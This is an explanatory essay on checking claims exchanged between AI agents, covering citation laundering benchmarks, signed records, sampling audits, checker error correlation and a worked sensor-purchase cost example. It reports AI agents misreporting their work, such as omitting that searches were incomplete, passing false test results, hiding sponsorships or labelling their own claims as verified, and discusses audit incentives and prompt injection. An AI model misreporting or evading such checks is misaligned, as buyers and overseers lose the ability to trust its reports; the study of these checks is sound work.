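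A log of everything an agent did isn't a substitute for this record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced an answer from what supports it. The manufacturer's agent might read a marketing page and then the fault log before it reports 2%. Both may have influenced the answer, but only the fault log supports it. A false item in an agent's memory can likewise cause an action without being evidence for anything. An engineer needs the full history of the run to find out why an agent failed, but to check a claim, a buyer needs the links from the claim to its evidence.

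### Five reports and one guess

The buyer also wants to know whether the sensor's battery lasts four years at minus 25 degrees. Its purchasing agent has five subagents each read a different web page, and all five report that it does.

The claim began with an installer who wrote on a forum, "I'd guess four years, but I never kept track." A distributor's help page repeated the figure and cited the forum. A trade magazine cited the help page, and a comparison site and a buying guide cited the magazine. The five reports therefore count as one source, an installer who admitted to guessing. This would be clear from the subagents' reports only if each one named the origin of the claim as well as the page where the subagent found it.

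Subagents that run on the same model may also share its mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents building a game chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. Five agents on one model might all misread an ambiguous repair ticket the same way, so the record should also name the model that interpreted each source.

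Agreement between sources is better evidence when each observed the facts separately. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The scouts' observations partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

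### Testing whether models notice a shared origin

In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) measured how often models mistake repetition for independent support. They built 100 scenarios about invented places, people and materials, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. Each scenario has five web pages and shows which page cites which. All the citations lead back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post or an unsourced wiki edit. In one scenario, four pages give the melting point of "Karneth bronze" as 924 °C, and all four cite a hobbyist with a garage furnace who admits to having no data. Ninety-six of the scenarios also have a control, in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim.

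Twelve models answered the questions and stated how well established each answer was. Seven presented 29% to 96% of the weakly sourced claims as established fact, and the other five presented 0% to 5%. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so they weren't doubting everything.

The table also shows the results of a narrower test. All figures are the percentage of claims that the model presented as established.

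| Model | Weak origin | Control | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
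| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |

When the six worst models presented a weak claim as established, they explicitly cited agreement between several sources 79% of the time. The rates depend heavily on which model wrote the scenarios. The five commercial models among the seven averaged 67% on the main set, which Claude Opus wrote, but 31% and 39% on smaller sets written by two other models. All ten commercial models stayed in the same group on every set.

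In the main test, the weak scenarios differ from the controls in both their citation links and the wording of the origin, so the test can't show what the careful models reacted to. A model could have noticed the hobbyist's confession and ignored the links. Jiao and colleagues therefore ran a narrower test in which they wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two links, so that the claim rested on either one registry entry or two independent ones.

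Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded decisively to the links. Claude Haiku and Sonnet, which had done almost perfectly in the main test, accepted most of the claims with a single origin. Accepting both versions doesn't prove that a model can't read the links, because it may treat one registry entry as enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually named the right origins when asked directly, but its answers stayed the same.

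The wording affected all the models. When the origin pages called the figure a personal guess, no model presented more than 4% of the claims as established, whether there was one origin or two. But agents often drop words like "guess" when they reword a claim. In a small trial of 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini presented none of the claims as established when every page kept the warning, and two when only the origin had it. When the origin was missing and only the confidently worded copies remained, it presented 23 as established.

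### Where a verdict worked better than the links

A list of citation links is raw data, and a model can misuse it. Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the complete list for 30 scenarios in which the claim had weak support, and it still presented 22 of the claims as established. When they told the model where each chain of citations began, the number fell to six. When they gave it the verdict, for example that everything rested on one unverified source, it presented none of the claims as established.

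A longer chain can make the links harder to use. In a separate test, GPT-4o had to identify which people in a chain had first-hand knowledge of an event and which had only heard about it. It made no mistakes when ordinary sentences described who had told whom, but with an explicit list of the same links, its accuracy was 25% for the person six steps from the witness.

An agent also has to pass on its assessment of the sources along with its answer. Four OpenAI models each read the pages, wrote a short briefing and then answered from the briefing alone. They presented 76% to 96% of the weak claims as established. When asked to label the sources, GPT-4o had recognised the problem in 97 of the 100 scenarios, but 76 of its answers from the briefing presented the claim as established. When its own label was attached to the briefing, only three did.

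Jiao and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8 read the pages once and write both the briefing and the label. The label gave the type of source, whether anyone had verified the claim, and the reason for the judgment. The four OpenAI models presented none of the 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 controls.

The label's format made no difference as long as no model reworded it. The results were still perfect when a program turned the label into a fixed English sentence. When Opus wrote the warning in its own words, the models still rejected every weak claim, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 controls because Opus sometimes added unnecessary doubts.

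This is strong evidence that a short conclusion can be more useful than the material it is based on. For the battery claim, a purchasing agent running on a cheap model would get more help from "one unverified guess, repeated by four pages" than from the five pages themselves.

### The label's author becomes the one to trust

The models followed wrong labels almost as often as correct ones. When GPT-4.1-mini did the labelling, it marked 41 of the 100 weak claims as independently supported. The four answering models then presented those claims as established in 159 of 164 cases. They didn't have the original pages, so they couldn't have found the mistakes, and the labeller in effect decided what they would believe.

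A manufacturer's agent could therefore mark its own 2% as "independently verified", and a purchasing agent that follows labels would accept this. The buyer should have its own agent, or a third party that gains nothing from the sale, write the label. The buyer should also keep the source identifiers next to the label so that someone can check it.

A designer can test a labelling model before relying on it, but the test has to include well-supported claims. Mistral-7B, a small open model, correctly labelled all 100 weak claims but only one of the 96 well-supported ones, because it called nearly everything weak. Nine of the 20 models that Jiao and colleagues tested, including some cheap models, made no mistakes on either kind. One of the nine, OpenAI's o4-mini, still presented 32% of the weak claims as established when it answered the questions normally. Asking for the label as a separate step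 can therefore help even if the same model writes the answer.

Careful labelling needn't cost much. At July 2026 prices, having Opus answer 1,000 questions directly cost $12.80, while having Opus label the sources and a cheaper model answer the questions cost $11.40. The saving grows if several agents reuse each label.

Real sources are harder to label than those in the scenarios, where every page shows what it cites. A real trade magazine may copy a figure without naming the source, so an agent has to infer copying from dates, quotations and similar wording, and it can be wrong. The labels also had no option for a single sound source that other pages repeat, such as a manufacturer's genuine test report. Jiao and colleagues have since added the number of independent sources to the label.

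They also tried 20 real cases of circular reporting, such as the false story that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. Given only the repeated claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Claude Opus presented one. Opus did better partly because it had already learned that several of the stories were false. For ten of the cases, the researchers added the unsourced Wikipedia edit that had started the story. GPT-4o-mini still accepted seven, treating the edit as one more source that agreed.

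### What a signature proves

A label or a figure can also change on its way to the buyer, by accident or through tampering. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose signed records that reveal such changes. Their method starts with a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact text. Changing even one character produces a different hash.

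When the manufacturer's agent releases its answer, the software that runs the agent calculates the hash and adds the company's name, the time, an expiry date and a single-use number. It then signs this record with a secret key. The agent never holds the key, so a malicious instruction in the fault log can't make the agent sign something itself. The buyer's software checks the signature against a list of known companies and recalculates the hash from the text it received. If someone has changed 3% to 2% along the way, the two hashes won't match.

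The signature shows which company released a text, but the text may still be false. If the manufacturer's agent invents the 2% figure, its software will sign it like any other answer. The signature would still be useful in a dispute, because the manufacturer would find it hard to deny having given the figure.

Liu and Yu also record who delegated work to whom. Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks a testing laboratory's agent for a cold-temperature result. If only the laboratory signs the record of this request, someone who stole its key could invent a test and claim that the manufacturer commissioned it. They therefore require both companies to sign. Each record also includes its position in the chain, so the buyer can tell if someone has removed an intermediary. The two signatures prove that the manufacturer approved the delegation, but not that the laboratory was competent or that it tested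 the right sensors.

The method assumes that the signing software is honest, that at least one of the two keys is still secret, and that impostors can't add themselves to the list of companies. The delegating company also has to be online to sign, or the request fails. In a trial that used both A2A and MCP, the signatures raised the average task time from 771 to 813 milliseconds. All the programs ran on one computer, so the trial didn't include the delays of a real network.

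Few systems offer this kind of protection. Wang and colleagues found few reports of records that reveal tampering or prove who made them. They also found that few systems record provenance in detail and use it for several purposes, such as checking claims, finding faults and recovering from errors. No benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain from source to answer. They built their collection by following citations from 15 chosen works, so they may have missed systems that do better. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a vendor's system keeps the necessary records, and should specify them in its request.

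### Passing a reference instead of a retelling

A signature covers the exact text of an answer, so it no longer matches once an agent summarises that answer. The signed original has to remain available, and the simplest way to do this is to store it and pass on its address. *Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, recommends this for agents that work in sequence. According to the slides, repeated summaries lose source links, qualifications and open questions first. An agent given the address can read the original, however many agents have passed the address on.

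Two AI companies describe doing this in their products. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that Claude Code, its programming agent, keeps file paths, stored queries and web links, and loads the data only when needed. Lin (2025), in *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, describes how Google's agent development kit stores large files under a name and version number. An agent normally sees only the name and a summary. It can load the full file for one step, after which the software removes the file from its context. Neither account measures how many errors this prevents.

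The two companies also use summaries. Anthropic reports that a subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return 1,000 to 2,000, and warns that heavy compression can remove details that only later prove important. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a subagent that reads a customer's full order history and passes on only 50 to 100 tokens. It recommends such a short summary when most of the material is irrelevant and the designer can specify exactly what to extract. Extracting a failure rate meets both conditions, but a search for unexpected faults doesn't, because the designer can't specify exactly what to look for.

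The UT Austin slides give an example of a supported finding, with separate fields for the claim, the file and line that support it, the commands the agent ran, any open questions and the address of the full report. A program can reject the message if the evidence field is empty, which saves the cost of having another model read it.

References work less well between companies, because the receiver may not have permission to open them. Microsoft (2026) similarly notes that when agents run as separate services, giving one service access to another's database breaks the boundary between them. The sender can instead include the necessary data in the message. A manufacturer that won't release its log can still send the log's hash with the 2%. If it later shows the log to an auditor, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that it is the same file, though not that the file was complete.

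A reference also doesn't help if the agent never follows it. Jiao and colleagues ran their scenarios through GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, with a simulated search engine. Its reports named the weak origin in every run, but it never opened that page. When running on GPT-4o-mini, it presented all 30 claims as established even when the page was available. The designer of a purchasing agent can avoid this by having ordinary software fetch the record behind any figure that could decide the order, instead of relying on the model to open the link.

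## Checking a random sample of the records

A buyer that can't obtain or read the whole log can still test the manufacturer's figure against part of it. Suppose the manufacturer's agent reports 60 failures among 3,000 sensors at cold sites, or 2%. The buyer's agent accepts the figure provisionally and checks it in four steps.

1. The manufacturer fixes the full list of 3,000 records, so that it can't change any of them unnoticed.
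2. The buyer's agent draws records at random from the list, and the manufacturer hands those over in full, including the technicians' notes.
3. The buyer's agent works out from each record whether the sensor failed under the agreed definition, and compares this with the manufacturer's classification.
4. It compares the records with a source outside the manufacturer's control, if one exists.

### Fixing the list before the draw

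If the manufacturer learns which records the buyer wants before finalizing the list, it only has to clean up those few. If it draws the sample itself, it can redraw until the sample looks good.

The manufacturer can fix the list without revealing it by using a cryptographic *commitment*. Its software adds secret random characters to each record, calculates a hash of the result, and sends the buyer the 3,000 hashes. The random characters stop the buyer from identifying a record by hashing guesses. When the manufacturer later hands over a record, it includes the secret characters so that the buyer can check the hash. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses the same method to check computers that run AI models, and names two properties the method needs. Binding means that nobody can change the data after committing, and unpredictability means that nobody knows at that point which items the draw will select.

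With a single buyer, the buyer's agent can pick the numbers once the hashes arrive. If outsiders also need to know that the draw was fair, or the manufacturer suspects the buyer of picking particular customers' records, the agents can use the method in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026). It relies on a public network that publishes a new random number every three seconds. The data holder registers its commitment with several independent servers, and the number published two rounds later determines the sample. Anyone can repeat the selection afterwards. The selection is fair as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and not enough members of the network collude to control the number. Committing to 100,000 records took a laptop about a fifth of a second. Nobody has yet used the current version in production.

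A dishonest manufacturer could still commit to several versions of the list, such as different orderings, and show the buyer only the one whose draw looks best. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 1,000 records are bad and 100 are drawn, the manufacturer escapes detection 35% of the time with one attempt and 88% of the time with five hidden attempts. Their servers therefore accept only one commitment under each agreed name, and the buyer asks the servers directly what they hold, so the manufacturer can't discard an unlucky draw. If the manufacturer refuses to hand over a drawn record, that record has to count as bad, because otherwise the manufacturer would withhold the bad ones.

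### What a commitment can't prove

Like a signature, a commitment prevents the records from being changed afterwards, but they may already be false or incomplete. If the manufacturer deletes the records of 150 drifting sensors and then commits to what is left, every hash will match.

Financial auditors have the same problem. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator for company auditors, explains that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones. The auditor has to sample from a source that would include the omitted items, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. The sensor buyer could ask another cold-storage company for the serial numbers of its sensors and look each one up in the manufacturer's list. A missing number would show that the list is incomplete, even if every record on it is accurate.

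An outside source can also expose false entries. *Hearsay* (2026) tested this by having a program tell a coding agent that a failed test had passed, which the agent's record then repeated. A check based on the operating system's own log detected the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 unaltered runs. For a sensor, the closest equivalent to that log is the temperature data held by the customer who used it.

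### How many records to draw

Let p be the share of records that contradict the claim and n the number drawn. Each draw misses the bad records with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the true failure rate is 7%, and the manufacturer reported 2% by classifying 150 failed sensors as working. Then 5% of the 3,000 records contradict its claim, and a random sample of 59 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This chance hardly depends on the length of the list, though the formula slightly understates it when the sample is a large part of a short list, because no record is drawn twice.

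| Share of records that contradict the claim | Chance of finding one in 59 | Chance of finding one in 300 | Records needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 2,995 |

The last row is the most dangerous case. Suppose one sensor in 1,000 freezes at a normal reading while the warehouse warms up, and a single failure can spoil $2 million worth of vaccines. A buyer that orders 3,000 sensors should expect three to have this defect, but a check of 59 records would miss it 94% of the time. Under *AS 2315*, auditors individually examine any item whose error alone could be too large to tolerate, and sample only the rest. The sensor buyer should likewise ask for every ticket that mentions spoiled goods, and draw its random sample from the others.

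A single contradiction doesn't prove dishonesty. If an honest manufacturer's clerks misclassify one record in 200, a sample of 59 will include at least one mistake about a quarter of the time. The buyer's agent should then estimate the number of errors in the whole list and draw more records if the answer could change the decision. It should also check whether the errors all favor the manufacturer, because clerical mistakes should sometimes make the sensors look worse than they are.

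### When a few records are enough to deter

The buyer may not need a 95% chance of catching a false answer if being caught is expensive. Suppose the manufacturer gains g from a false answer that escapes detection and loses L if the buyer detects it, and let q be the chance of detection. On average, lying costs more than it brings in when

qL > (1 − q)g, or q > g/(g + L).

With g = $1,000 and L = $9,000, a detection chance above 10% is enough. If 5% of the records are false, checking three at random gives a 14% chance of finding a false one. The buyer could instead check 59 records on one order in nine, provided the manufacturer can't predict which orders will be checked. If only one record in 1,000 is false, the buyer has to check 106 records to reach a 10% chance.

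The condition assumes that the manufacturer loses L when caught. A penalty that no court will enforce, or that the contract doesn't mention, adds nothing to L. Reputation adds little if the manufacturer can return under a new name, and an agent's identity may be only a cryptographic key that costs nothing to create. New identities also allow repeated attempts. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that, with a 10% chance of detection per attempt, five hidden attempts raise the necessary penalty from 9 to 99,999 times the gain. Their planned deployment admits institutions by invitation and gives each a single identity. A buyer without that control can hold back part of the payment until it has finished checking.

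The threat of a penalty doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because an agent that misreads a site code isn't weighing a gain against a penalty. The threat may persuade the manufacturer to test its agent better, but until then the buyer is protected only by finding the error, which requires checking 59 records rather than three.

The buyer also has to keep checking even when it finds nothing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models one AI that answers and another that decides whether to audit. Strong penalties make the first AI behave, so the second comes to see auditing as wasteful and stops, which gives the first a reason to misbehave again. Under the paper's assumptions, whatever fixed habits the two AIs adopt, at least one has a reason to change. A designer can avoid this cycle by setting the rate of checks in ordinary software, so that the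 purchasing agent can't reduce it.

### Choosing agents by their own scores

A buyer that compares several sellers by their unchecked claims may do worse than if it ignored those claims. Prakash calls this the "provenance paradox" and tested it in March 2026 with ten simulated agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and the other three exaggerated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to put them at the top of the list. A program assigned 100 tasks under each of three rules.

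| How the program chose an agent | Average quality of the work | Tasks given to exaggerating agents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest self-reported score | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest verified score | 0.95 | 0% |

Taking the highest claim selects for exaggeration. A buyer that picks the manufacturer with the lowest claimed failure rate takes the same risk.

Prakash varied the number of agents, the share that exaggerated and how much they exaggerated. The paradox, in which self-reported scores do worse than random choice, appeared in only 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly those where at least 30% of agents exaggerated and the exaggerations were medium or large. Verified scores did best in every combination, but Prakash set them equal to the agents' true quality, and a real test would be less accurate.

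A small trial with real models gives weaker support. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second Haiku that could write only one or two sentences but claimed the highest quality. Over ten tasks, with Sonnet as the judge, choosing a model by self-reported scores gave an average mark of 8.90 out of 10. Choosing by verified scores raised the average to 9.30, the same as choosing at random.

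### How well models check records

The formula assumes that the buyer's agent recognises every bad record it draws. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) measured how often models do this when they have the raw data. The researchers sampled 300 numbers that AI agents had added or changed while revising research papers. People recomputed 122 of them by hand and found 16 errors.

| Check | Errors found, out of 16 | Correct numbers flagged |
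|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked to flag errors | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked how likely each number was to be wrong | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked the same | 12 | 10 |
| A program that reran the writing agent's calculation | 14 | 27 |
| The program or Opus | 16 | 31 |

The false alarms look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the 122 numbers included every one a checker had flagged. Asking Sonnet for a probability on each number more than doubled the errors it found, so a designer should ask for a judgment on every record instead of a list of problems.

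If the checker recognises only a share s of the bad records, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ. When 5% of all records are bad and the agent samples 59, that chance is 90% for a checker that recognises 12 of 16 errors and 52% for one that recognises 4 of 16. A larger sample makes up for random oversights, but it doesn't help if the agent misses every drifting sensor for the same reason, such as trusting the word "recalibrated". *AS 2315* warns that an auditor who fails to recognise errors may miss them even after examining every item.

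The program's two misses happened because the writing agent calculated something slightly different from what the text claimed. In one case it counted 14 data series, but only 12 were distinct. A manufacturer's program could count return tickets when the claim is about sensors. *NumTrace* (2026) reports the same weakness in agents that analyse company filings. At least 91.6% of their claims passed a check of the value, but on one type of filing only 65% to 83% passed a check that the value belonged to the right quantity. The buyer's agent should therefore write its own calculation from the agreed definition instead of rerunning the vendor's.

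A failed check can also be the checker's fault. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) examined ten software repairs that an agent on their own platform had reported as done, and couldn't confirm four of them at the stated place. Two of the four were in a different file, one was in a different directory, and the researchers couldn't reproduce their own verdict on the last. A ticket number that matches no ticket may be a typing error, so the buyer should ask about it before treating the record as false.

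Long records are harder to check than short ones. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether agents' work met specific requirements and compared the answers with human labels. The best model scored 94.7 out of 100 on research reports of about 7,000 tokens and 89.4 on coding sessions of about 49,000. Human annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5, so the best models were about as reliable as people. But when one call contained four or five requirements, every model tested did worse on the coding sessions, often by more than 10 points. The buyer's agent should check one sensor history per call.

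Even a good checker will raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound records, it will raise about three false alarms in a sample of 59, so someone has to review the flagged records before the buyer accuses anyone.

The check should also run automatically, not only when the purchasing agent asks for it. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had Sonnet revise them. When Sonnet could choose whether to use a checking tool, an average of 2.96 errors remained, compared with 3.08 when it had no tool. When the same check ran automatically after each edit, no errors remained.

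### Checkers that share mistakes

Adding a second model helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. A model that grades another will mark a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake.

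Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much several checkers are worth together. If n models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten small open-model judges, made from five models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 when choosing the better of two answers, so they were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, which made the three worth only 1.4. Using different companies' models didn't help much, because leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from the same one.

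Combining six leading models with five small open ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so the added independence didn't make up for the weaker judges.

Peng and colleagues found less overlap in errors among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, only 16% to 21%. This is still more than chance, since independent errors at those accuracies would overlap by roughly 4% to 7%. The overlap may be lower because checking a specific requirement leaves less room for shared taste than choosing between two answers. It is therefore better to ask a pair of checkers "Did this sensor ever read two degrees wrong?" than "Is this sensor reliable?"

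*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when all the checkers make the same internally consistent mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of cases with trusted answers. After a technician classifies a hundred old tickets, the sensor buyer's designer could run each candidate checker on them and choose two that rarely miss the same tickets.

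## A worked case: buying sensors on a vendor's word or from its records

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warehouse company needs 1,000 sensors and has two offers. Vendor A charges €50 per sensor. The buyer sees a 70% chance that A's failure rate is 2% and a 30% chance that it is 8%. Vendor B charges €56 per sensor and has a known failure rate of 3%. Each failure costs the buyer €400.

| Choice | Price | Expected cost of failures | Total per sensor |
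|---|---|---|---|
| A, if its rate is 2% | €50 | €8 | €58 |
| A, if its rate is 8% | €50 | €32 | €82 |
| B | €56 | €12 | €68 |

Without further information, a sensor from A has an expected cost of 0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 82 = €65.20. That is less than B's €68, so the buyer orders from A.

If the buyer knew A's true rate, it would order from A if the rate were 2% and from B if it were 8%. The expected cost would then be 0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 68 = €61 per sensor. Perfect information would therefore save €4.20 per sensor, or €4,200 on the order, and no reply from A can be worth more than that.

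### What each reply is worth

A reply has value only if it makes the buyer switch to B at the right time. Switching saves €14 per sensor if A's rate is 8% and wastes €10 if it is 2%. Let d be the chance that a reply makes the buyer switch when A is bad, and f the chance that it does so when A is good. Over 1,000 sensors,

value = 1,000 × (0.3 × 14 × d − 0.7 × 10 × f) = 4,200d − 7,000f.

**A bare verdict.** When A's sensors are bad, its agent admits this with probability h and otherwise replies "good". It never calls good sensors bad, so f is 0 and the verdict is worth 4,200h. A reply of "good" is only weak reassurance, since with h at 0.5 it lowers the chance that A's sensors are bad from 30% to 18%.

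The buyer can estimate h from past purchases. If ten products turned out badly and the vendors' agents had warned about six of them, h is roughly 0.6. Without such a record, the buyer shouldn't assume h is high, because the models in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment often failed to mention a sponsorship.

The buyer's agent reads every record in the full log but reaches the wrong conclusion about A 5% of the time, whether A is good or bad. The log is then worth 4,200 × 0.95 − 7,000 × 0.05 = €3,640, or €3,600 after the €40 cost of reading it.

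Suppose the buyer reads 50 random sensor records and switches to B if three or more of those sensors failed. That happens 77.4% of the time if A's failure rate is 8% and 7.8% of the time if it is 2%, so the sample is worth about €2,700 before reading costs. Three is the best cut-off, since the sample would be worth about €2,000 with a cut-off of two and about €2,290 with a cut-off of four. This sample estimates the failure rate, whereas a spot check looks for records that contradict a claim.

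The verdict is as valuable as the log when 4,200h = 3,600, or h ≈ 0.86, and as valuable as the sample when 4,200h = 2,700, or h ≈ 0.64.

| Chance that A's agent admits bad news | Best request | Second best |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.86 | Verdict | Full log |
| 0.64 to 0.86 | Full log | Verdict |
| Below 0.64 | Full log | Random sample |

If A refuses to release its log, a buyer that thinks h is 0.5 should make the second-best request, a random sample, which is worth €600 more than the verdict.

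Since the verdict is free, the buyer can also ask for it first and read the log only if the reply is "good". With h at 0.5, the verdict exposes half of the bad cases, and the log catches 95% of the rest. Using both is worth about €3,710, or €110 more than the log alone. If h is above about 0.9, the buyer should stop after the verdict, because so few bad cases remain that misreading the log would do more harm than reading it could prevent.

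### Whether €40 is a realistic reading cost

dpa-AFX's *Devisen* (2026) reports that the euro fell to $1.0807 on 3 December 2026, so €40 was about $43. How much text this amount pays for depends on the model and the length of the records.

*Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (2026) measured how many tokens a model uses to label a table one row at a time. Each row took about 120 or 184 tokens of input, depending on the task, and about five tokens of output. Suppose A's log covers 3,000 sensors with 20 rows each, and each row takes 150 tokens of input and five of output. Labeling the whole log would then take 9 million tokens of input and 300,000 of output.

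The table uses the list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| Model | Dollars per million tokens, input / output | Cost of reading the log once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 / 40 | €78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 | €39 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 / 15 | €29 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 / 10 | €19 |
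| Claude Haiku 5.5, short prompts | 0.10 / 0.50 | €1 |

So €40 is a realistic price for having a strong model read a log of this size once. A model that reasons at length about each row would cost more, because providers charge for reasoning as output. A buyer that can wait would pay half as much with Anthropic's batch service.

Measured costs are similar. In *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026), agents searched half of each of ten large collections, about 247,000 documents in all, for every document of a certain kind, such as medical papers that report a particular drug reaction. Claude Opus 5.5, which usually divided the documents among cheaper subagents, cost $317, or about $32 per collection. A program that had GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, read every document cost $29 for all ten. In *Insights Generator* (2026), one analysis of a collection of agents' logs cost about $5 with a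 single coding agent and $38 to $44 with the two most expensive systems.

Searching the log would cost an agent much less than reading all of it. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), answering a question about an archive of scanned financial records cost an average of $0.62 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $2.45 with Gemini 4 Argon. If A labels its failures consistently, a program can count them, and OpenAI charges as little as three cents for a 20-minute session to run the program.

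A low bill can also mean the agent skipped most of the log. In the MExAS test, GPT-6.1 Sol cost less than $4 per collection, but it processed only 6% as many tokens as the documents contained and found 63% of the documents it was looking for. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly searched with rules they wrote after looking at a few examples. In 184 of their 200 runs, they didn't report in the final message that the search was incomplete.

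Reading costs are also falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price a fifth lower than the previous version's. This hardly matters on an order for 1,000 sensors, because even doubling the €40 reading cost would only move the crossing point between the log and the verdict from 0.86 to 0.85.

### An order of ten sensors

If the buyer needs only ten sensors, each reply is worth a hundredth as much, but reading the log still costs €40. Perfect information is worth €42 and the log is worth €36.40, so the buyer would lose €3.60 by reading it. The free verdict is worth €42h, or €21 if h is 0.5, so it is the better request.

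The log is worth its cost at 11 or more sensors, but it beats the verdict only at 26 or more when h is 0.5, and at 143 or more when h is 0.8.

Fifty random records would be worth €27 on this small order. The model could read them for less than a euro, but someone also has to arrange the draw and look at any doubtful tickets. If that work costs more than €6, requesting the verdict is still the best choice at h = 0.5.

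This result depends on the price of reading the log. If Claude Haiku 5.5 could read it for €1 without making more mistakes, the log would be worth about €35 after costs, and it would be worth more than the verdict whenever h was below 0.84.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table keeps h at 0.5 and the order at 1,000 sensors. The sample's value doesn't include reading costs.

| Change | Verdict | Full log | 50 random records | Best request |
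|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2,100 | €3,600 | €2,700 | Full log |
| The buyer's agent misreads the log 20% of the time | €2,100 | €1,920 | €2,700 | Random sample |
| A removes failures from the log in half of the cases where its sensors are bad | €2,100 | €1,710 | €2,700 | Random sample |
| An intermediary turns a tenth of "bad" verdicts into "good" | €1,890 | €3,600 | €2,700 | Full log |

If the agent reaches the wrong conclusion from the log with probability e, the log is worth 4,200 − 11,200e, less the €40. It is worth less than the sample when e exceeds 13%, and above 37% the buyer would do better not to read the log.

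Small errors on individual records can add up to a wrong conclusion. In the MExAS test, about 5% of the documents in each collection were correct matches. GPT-6 Luna found 81% of them, but only 44% of the documents it returned were correct. An agent with the same error rates would count about 7% failures among sensors whose true failure rate is 2%. A and B cost the same when A's failure rate is 4.5%, so a buyer that believed the count would wrongly switch to B. The comparison is rough because many of the test's tasks required harder judgments than whether a sensor failed. A buyer that knows its agent's error rates can correct the count for them.

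Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that required evidence from files, databases and documents. When agents looked at the data and still got the answer wrong, they had usually selected the wrong part of it, which careful arithmetic wouldn't prevent. For example, an agent might count failures at all of A's sites instead of only the cold ones. Some models answered without looking at the data. GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the tasks without using a tool, although its instructions were to compute from the data.

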